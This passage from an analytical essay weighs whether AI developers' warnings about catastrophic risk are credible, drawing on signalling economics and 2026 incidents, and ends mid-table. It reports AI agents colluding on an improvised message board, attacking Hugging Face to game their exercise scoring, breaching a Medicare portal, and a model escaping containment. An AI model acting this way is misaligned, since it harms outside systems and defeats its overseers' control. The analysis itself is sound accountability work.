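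But the threat of lawsuits does little to discourage false warnings. If an executive says that AI in general may escape human control, a plaintiff can make little use of the statement because it doesn't mention a product. Companies whose warnings are true also have the most to fear from lawsuits, since a developer that knows its model is harmless can call it terrifying without expecting any victims to sue. Penalties for misleading investors or regulators do more to discourage invented dangers, and SB 53 includes a penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk.

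### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers. Her main example was military AI, which she said armed forces already use to kill people. The ABC News report also lists surveillance, uncontrolled hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres among the subjects that companies find less comfortable.

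Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI industry benefits from warning of catastrophe in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. When evidence that smoking was harmful mounted in 1953, he writes, cigarette executives asked for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of an accident. AI executives have instead talked up catastrophes that haven't happened. He argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

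Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed proven risks and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

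That sequence fits the distraction theory, but there is also a simpler explanation. Politicians may have started talking about more powerful AI because they had just seen ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than meeting in secret to plan a strategy.

A better objection is that many large technology firms play the risks down. Meta faces at least as much legal trouble over present harms as Anthropic does. Kayser-Bril himself describes how, when Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak. If talking about extinction reliably helped a company escape such trouble, Meta would have strong reason to do it too. Instead it has favoured the open release of models and objected to California's SB 1047.

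This objection counts against the claim that the whole industry shares a strategy. It is weaker against the claim that a single company has one, because a tactic that benefits Anthropic may not benefit Meta, or Nvidia, which sells fewer chips if training slows down. Shoker's complaint doesn't depend on any company having a strategy, because legislators have limited time, and even sincere warnings about superintelligence may lead them to neglect military AI.

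By late 2026, though, it had become harder to separate future dangers from present ones. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the company was warning about loss of control partly because of incidents like these.

### Influence over the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the writer and political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but calls Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The plan would require every frontier developer to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Karpf would rather existing regulators act. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

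Economists and political scientists have studied this problem, which they call regulatory capture, for decades. In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies welcome strict regulation because it keeps new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company has not captured policymakers if it lobbies successfully for a good law, or if it benefits from a bad law it had no part in.

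The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what AI companies wanted from policymakers, showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy, and asked which mattered most at the time. The commonest answers were:

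- agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss (15 interviews)
- advocacy, such as private meetings and social events (13)
- influence over academic research, for example through funding (10)
- information management, usually by withholding facts (9)

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all, which is the opposite of Stigler's fear. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and most thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. However, one former congressional staffer made a point close to Karpf's complaint, that a large company might want the law to copy its existing practices, which would save it money and force its competitors to catch up.

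These numbers, now nearly three years old, measure what a small group of experts thought important, not how much influence companies had. One expert doubted that AI companies were trying to use regulation against competitors, because the companies' own products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, since Karpf reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. Another expert said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That still applies to anyone hoping to build a frontier model, but not to the makers of small custom models whom Sacks mentions.

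Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some people who accuse others of regulatory capture. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in AI startups that would have to follow new rules. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings solely because he has a financial interest would have to dismiss many of his critics' claims for the same reason.

Sincere and self-interested people often want the same law. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called them "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked being able to sell illegal alcohol when the legal shops were closed. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while pleasing both groups. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study saw a similar risk in AI, where people with more selfish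 goals can co-opt a company's genuine support for regulation.

The Baptists in Yandle's story could still be right about alcohol, even though bootleggers gained from the law they supported. The story suggests looking at the details of a law, because the two groups' interests differ there. For example, a bootlegger wants the shops closed but doesn't want the police to search his cellar.

Some details of Amodei's proposal are inconvenient for Anthropic. He opposes letting a federal law shield companies from lawsuits or override most stricter state laws, a position Mowshowitz applauds. A company that only wanted to make things easier for itself would have asked for both protections. Still, Anthropic risks very little by taking this position before Congress starts to bargain. If legislators offered Anthropic protection from lawsuits as part of a compromise, its response would be better evidence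 of its motives than the essay is.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Cigarette makers and nuclear companies played down their dangers to protect sales, and AI developers have the same incentive. A company that announces a dangerous capability may have to delay the model, and it may frighten customers and attract investigators, while a competitor can release something similar without comment.

In nine of the interviews for Wei and colleagues' study, interviewees mentioned companies that used their private knowledge to shape what others knew. Examples included OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models and companies' reluctance to describe their training data. The researchers add that many firms supported regulation of general-purpose AI in public but were much less supportive in private.

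Whether a company gains by warning depends on what the warning is about. An executive who says that AI might threaten humanity within a few years gets attention and doesn't have to withdraw anything from sale, but one who says that the company's own model broke out of its test environment can expect questions from senators. If companies follow their interests, the public will therefore hear too many general warnings about the future of AI and too few specific ones about particular products.

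### What a biased speaker can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker with a known bias can convey through cheap talk. Their standard example adapts easily to AI.

In a simple example, an AI model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely at the start. The company knows the level, d, and the government does not. The government wants rules whose strictness equals d. The company wants strictness of d + b, where b is its bias, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. Each side dislikes rules that are stricter than it wants as much as rules that are looser by the same amount, and it dislikes large gaps much more than small ones.

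Suppose b is 0.1. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would always gain by exaggerating a little. But it can credibly say whether the danger is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at

1/2 − 2b = 0.3.

The government responds to "low" with strictness of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A company whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. A company does better by saying "low" if its model is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, so no company gains by lying.

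The biased company's report is still true, but "high" now covers everything from 0.3 to 1. When the bias reaches 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero and the company's reports carry no information. If the company instead wants rules 0.1 laxer than the government does, the line moves up to 0.7. That company warns less often, and each warning is stronger evidence of danger. For example, people would have good reason to listen if Jensen Huang announced that models trained on Nvidia's chips were too dangerous to release.

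The model assumes that the government knows the company's bias. In the real debate, people disagree even about the direction of that bias, since a developer might want strict rules for the industry but lenient treatment for its own next product.

When outsiders can check a company's evidence, withholding it can reveal that the results are bad. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Suppose five developers have all tested their models and all want to look safe. The developer with the safest model publishes its results. Customers then assume that each of the other four models is of average safety for that group, so the developer of the second safest does better by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to the third and the fourth, so customers can infer that the one developer still silent has the most dangerous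 model.

This unravelling stops if customers can't tell whether a developer ran the test, or if the developer has honest reasons for secrecy. Both are common in AI. A developer may never have tested for a particular danger, and publishing the details of a cyberattack could help people carry it out.

Companies can also back up a warning with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive if they didn't believe the warning. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education, in which a degree shows employers that someone is able because less able people would find it harder to get. The difference in cost between honest and dishonest signallers matters more than the size of the cost. Holding back a model can create such a difference. The company loses sales whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous, but it avoids a possible disaster if it thinks so and gains only a better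 reputation if it thinks the model is safe. The delay is therefore convincing only if the lost sales are worth more than the reputation.

### A worked example

People who sell umbrellas gain from a forecast of rain, and sometimes it rains anyway. A motive to say something does not make it false. What matters is how much more often the speaker says it when it is true than when it isn't:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ chance of a warning if there is none).

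All the numbers that follow are invented. If 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, the chance that any one of them is dangerous starts at 20%.

| How companies behave | Warn if dangerous | Warn if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are cheap and often profitable | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| False warnings are costly | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
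| All warnings are costly | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

In the first row, companies warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 48 of the 80 safe ones. Only 18 of the 66 warnings are true, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 27%. A sceptic would be right to give the warning little weight, but would have no reason to become less worried because of it.

If false warnings hurt the companies that issue them, companies warn about only 8 safe models. Then 18 of 26 warnings are true, so the chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, rises to about 69%. The dangerous models haven't changed, and warnings are more informative only because companies issue fewer of them about safe models.

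The last row shows what happens when every warning is expensive. Companies give only 14 warnings, 10 of them true, so the warnings are slightly more reliable still. But 10 of the 86 models that companies say nothing about are dangerous, so a model without a warning has a 12% chance of being dangerous. A government that punished companies for warning could easily produce this result.

A warning should reassure people in one case, when companies with safe models are more likely to warn than companies with dangerous ones. This could happen if companies with dangerous models usually kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, while those with safe models liked to boast. If the first group warned 40% of the time and the second 60%, a warning would lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 14%. Someone who thinks warnings are purely advertising might believe this, but they would have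 to argue that companies are more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear, not just show that companies profit from warnings.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed up their warnings by pausing some training after their agents attacked or intruded on real systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. They also had to avoid slowing down so much that customers left for a competitor's better model.

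OpenAI's September pause came after an internal research model escaped containment on the 20th. The model had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep its training environment off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. On 1 October, it restarted reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and internal use of its most capable models, according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days.

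OpenAI lost that research time, along with some computing work. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept working normally, so the pause didn't interrupt sales. OpenAI spoke of a real competitive disadvantage, and 11 days may matter in a close race, but the pause was a small sacrifice for a company warning about threats to humanity.

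Outsiders also had trouble checking it. OpenAI did not announce that training had restarted until 23 October, more than three weeks later. Until then, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was still on. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had enough access to find several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so such evaluators might have been able to confirm when training stopped and restarted.

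The pause has two other obvious explanations. OpenAI had a security flaw and may have needed to stop work to fix it, whatever its managers thought about superintelligence. The pause was also useful publicity. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Two days later, when the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the pause. The pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its models that month, but much weaker evidence for its predictions about later models.

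Anthropic took broader action in November. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model until January and moved more than 100 technical employees who had been making models more capable or running them to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

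*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Lifland estimated a much smaller loss, of two or three days' progress. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models. The staff transfers may be the most expensive part. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and at that rate 100 people would cost $40 million a year, not counting the work they would otherwise have done.

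Outsiders can't see why Anthropic has held back a release, and the training delay is even harder to judge because Amodei measured it against an internal schedule. A company could claim a delay by exaggerating how ambitious its original plan was. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the planning documents and see whether training had begun. Amodei says the company has started working with such evaluators, so an independent check is at least possible.

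Amodei said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was not responding to an incident. That makes the delay more informative, because a company that has just had an accident may have to pause regardless of what it believes about the danger. But Anthropic was under other pressure. Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees thought the strongest internal models were unsafe to release. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies.

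Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The jump doesn't prove that Amodei announced the delay to please investors, and share prices can move for several reasons at once, but it does make it harder to call the delay a sacrifice. So does Amodei's own theory that responsible behaviour attracts recruits, because if he is right, the talent Anthropic gains offsets some of the money it loses by delaying.

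Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Such rules would also make pauses easier to interpret. If a company had committed in advance to stop under certain conditions, and evaluators confirmed when it stopped and restarted, it would have less freedom to pause when it was convenient.

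A more revealing test of Anthropic may come in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has already had favourable headlines for the first six weeks. A second six weeks would cost about as much but probably earn less praise, so it would be better evidence that the company believes what it says.

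## How have the companies' warnings and silences turned out?

Companies have incentives both to exaggerate dangers and to keep quiet about them, so the incentives alone can't show whether they have done either. Their record is a better guide, judged by what outsiders could check at the time as well as by what happened later.

### GPT-2

OpenAI issued the first famous warning of this kind in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version, along with samples from the full one, and said it would discuss the decision again in six months. Some researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity.

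OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released a copy, using computing worth about $50,000. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), described what its partners had learned. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

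The capability claim was therefore true, and the conduct claim was mostly false for that model. The slow release may have prevented misuse, although the Brown copy was available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original and caused no noticeable trouble. OpenAI was honest in publishing evidence against its own warning, but it was less accurate about how soon the danger would arrive. In May 2024 it reported disrupting five covert influence operations that had used its models, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result.

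### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a more specific reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's main evidence was the thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found.

Outsiders couldn't check most of these findings, because describing a flaw before its owner has fixed it shows attackers where to look. For some findings, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the document, but once the document is public, anyone can confirm that it produces the same string. Anthropic could therefore prove later that it had known about a flaw in April, though only for the flaws it chose to reveal.

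A few organisations had enough access to test the warning themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. More effort may have gone into one search than the other, but Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its own browser.

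The sceptics had some evidence too. AISLE, a security company, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and several models spotted the flaws. This is much easier than searching a whole operating system, because someone has already chosen where to look. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had emphasised the number of flaws Mythos found, the weaker part of its case.

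It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview would have been dangerous if everyone could have used it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If attackers do little damage with such models, that could be because the safeguards work, because defenders used the two months well, or because Anthropic overestimated the danger.

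### AI speeding up AI research

Anthropic was not warning about automated research at the start of 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Mythos's jump in capability, quotes the company saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, and it called those interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". By September, Amodei was warning that progress had become drastically faster, mainly because of AI.

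METR checked this warning from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

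The part of the case that METR could publish relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

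A twofold acceleration is compatible with Anthropic's report that its staff had become four times as productive. Thomas Kwa of METR has looked at how much research can speed up when coding gets faster but other work remains a bottleneck, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. If researchers split their time evenly between coding and other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, they could finish only twice as many projects even if AI wrote all the code instantly.

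Amodei's warning was right about the direction and, as far as anyone can tell, roughly right about the scale. It was also more accurate than the forecasts of some well-informed outsiders. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz finds their surprise odd, since people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops". On this subject, a reader who believed Amodei's September essay would have been closer to the truth than one who dismissed it as marketing.

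### The wording of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's formal risk report disclosed less than its chief executive did. The version published in August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR also read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers in the private report, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

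Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true. METR's later finding that progress had doubled doesn't prove it false, because that figure includes gains from causes other than AI. But the sentence was incomplete more than dishonest, because Anthropic presented a close call as settled and readers had no way of knowing how close it was.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also a researcher at METR, went further and wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. On 10 November,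 five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic described a figure of 1.97 as less than two, when it could easily have rounded up if its main aim were to frighten the public. One would expect this from a developer that finds it easier to warn about AI in general than about its own models.

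METR (2026) had already criticised the same part of Anthropic's February 2026 report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used AI, but because of the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, the answers gave little information about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. By contrast, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, it thought the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. The quality of Anthropic's reporting apparently varies by subject, and its reporting on automated research has been weak.

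The public also cannot check the best evidence behind the November assessment. Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Bottlenecks largely determine whether the acceleration will continue, so readers have to trust METR on the question that matters most for forecasting. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason.

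### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of difficult hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. The company intended each agent to work alone. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents made contact on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

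The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't do. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment, but took part anyway. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scoring system never included the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing.

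Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the attack "exactly what has been predicted", with separate agents cooperating against their instructions and gathering knowledge and abilities that could be useful for almost any goal. The underlying fault had appeared a decade earlier in a game-playing program that OpenAI mentions in its own account. The program circled round collecting targets instead of finishing a boat race because it had learned to pursue the score rather than the task.

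Cotra's experience suggests that such predictions were not very precise. She had discussed the risks of advanced AI in public for years before she helped investigate the attack, yet she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that her initial idea of what had happened was fundamentally incorrect. She lists five things she was very wrong about, starting with the scale. The developers' general warnings about loss of control did come true in a small way, but they evidently didn't prepare OpenAI, which ran the exercises with weaker safeguards than it used for its public products.

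The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show how slowly the company understood what was going on:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 5 July: after agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or grasp what the agents' communication meant, and the exercises resumed.
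- 11 and 12 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- 19 July: a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

OpenAI disclosed its role promptly once it knew. But the victim had gone public first, and someone at OpenAI had seen an early sign about eight weeks before the announcement. The delay was mainly a failure of competence, so a government that relied on OpenAI to report dangerous behaviour would have heard nothing in June even if everyone at the company had been honest.

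The first disclosure also left out a good deal. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the attack involved more agents than previously known. Wijk and colleagues learned this during six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back and gave them fuller records. They still had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agreed scope of their review excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair.

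They also admit to a conflict that any invited investigator would face. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its agents. Others wanted a fuller explanation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" when he opened his Senate inquiry, and cited recent warnings about existential risk in support of it. Hawley said Altman turned down an invitation to testify to his subcommittee on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Altman may have had legal reasons, since an advocacy group had sued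 OpenAI over the break-in the day before (California also sued in November). Still, he had been willing to talk to senators in 2023, when the danger was hypothetical and concerned the whole industry.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

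OpenAI's degree of fault depends on when it learned of the breach. If its staff discovered it only by searching old records after the July attack, the company's monitoring was poor. If someone there knew in June, the company failed to tell the people whose system its agent had entered. Either way, the government went about three months without knowing it should look for damage.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. The company deserves some credit for publishing the list, but the list also means that its agents had misbehaved repeatedly before they attacked Hugging Face. A public warning before the attack would have been very useful to anyone running a website.

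### Safety frameworks that loosened

Companies have also weakened some of their promises about future dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The next month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some insider threats.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 framework had committed it to pause training if it could not make more capable models safe enough. The new version dropped the promise to do this regardless of what other companies did. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping training while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. The same revision introduced regular risk reports, some of which METR later criticised.

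The companies hid nothing here, since anyone could compare the old frameworks with the new ones. But a promise to stop at a certain point reassures people mainly because they expect it to still apply when the company gets there. Kaplan's reason for dropping the promise is consistent with Anthropic's own case for binding rules, but a legislator who had decided in 2024 that Anthropic's framework made a law unnecessary would have relied on a commitment the company could withdraw. Anthropic had not given up on restraint altogether. In November it delayed training its next model, though no rule required it to.

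### Counting disclosures across the industry

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so studies that score many companies by the same criteria are also useful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

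The fall doesn't measure growing secrecy alone, because the researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions. They also collected information on some companies, including Anthropic, by hand because those companies had not submitted a report. But they did find cases where companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish.

Developers usually publish tests of what their models can do and what risks they pose, but give outsiders too little detail to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can look more capable than it is, so without this information it is harder to check a company's claims about capability, whether they are warnings or boasts. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest developers want to avoid the bottom of the index but have little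 reason to aim for the top.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could only score what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero.

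*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the annual reports and other public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, not only AI developers, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. Almost no company in the whole sample mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts in a companion study had rated both among the most severe risks.

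The researchers drew their sample in December 2025, before OpenAI or Anthropic could have appeared in it, so the results don't directly cover the companies that warn most. They are still evidence against the theory that talk of catastrophe is good for business throughout the industry. Kayser-Bril argued that warnings about extinction distract people from discrimination, but these developers admit to discrimination more readily than to anything else. However, annual reports are written for investors, and a company may say something different to journalists or in an executive's essay.

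### What employees have said

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, but in May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Few people would take that risk for a warning they didn't believe, so his refusal was stronger evidence of sincerity than most of what the companies have done. It is weaker evidence that he was right. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In June 2024 he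 and twelve other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns in public.

The agreements also make it harder to infer much from the lack of complaints by former OpenAI employees before 2024. That silence seemed mildly reassuring at the time, but some of them might have kept quiet to protect their savings.

By 2026 employees were speaking more freely. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic to call for a pause. An Axios report of 24 November suggested that others shared his worries. It said that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use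 only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

People who talk to reporters or resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, so Axios's account can't show how common these views are. An anonymous survey of everyone with access to the models would be more informative. But the employees were describing specific systems they had seen, and their statements about containment fit what OpenAI had already admitted about its own agents.

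### The pattern, and the silences nobody knows about

| Case | What outsiders could check at the time | What followed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A smaller model and some samples | Little misuse | Competence: OpenAI expected harm too soon |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests by a few organisations; hashes of secret findings | A real jump in exploiting flaws; a less clear one in finding them | Completeness: most of the flaws were secret at first |
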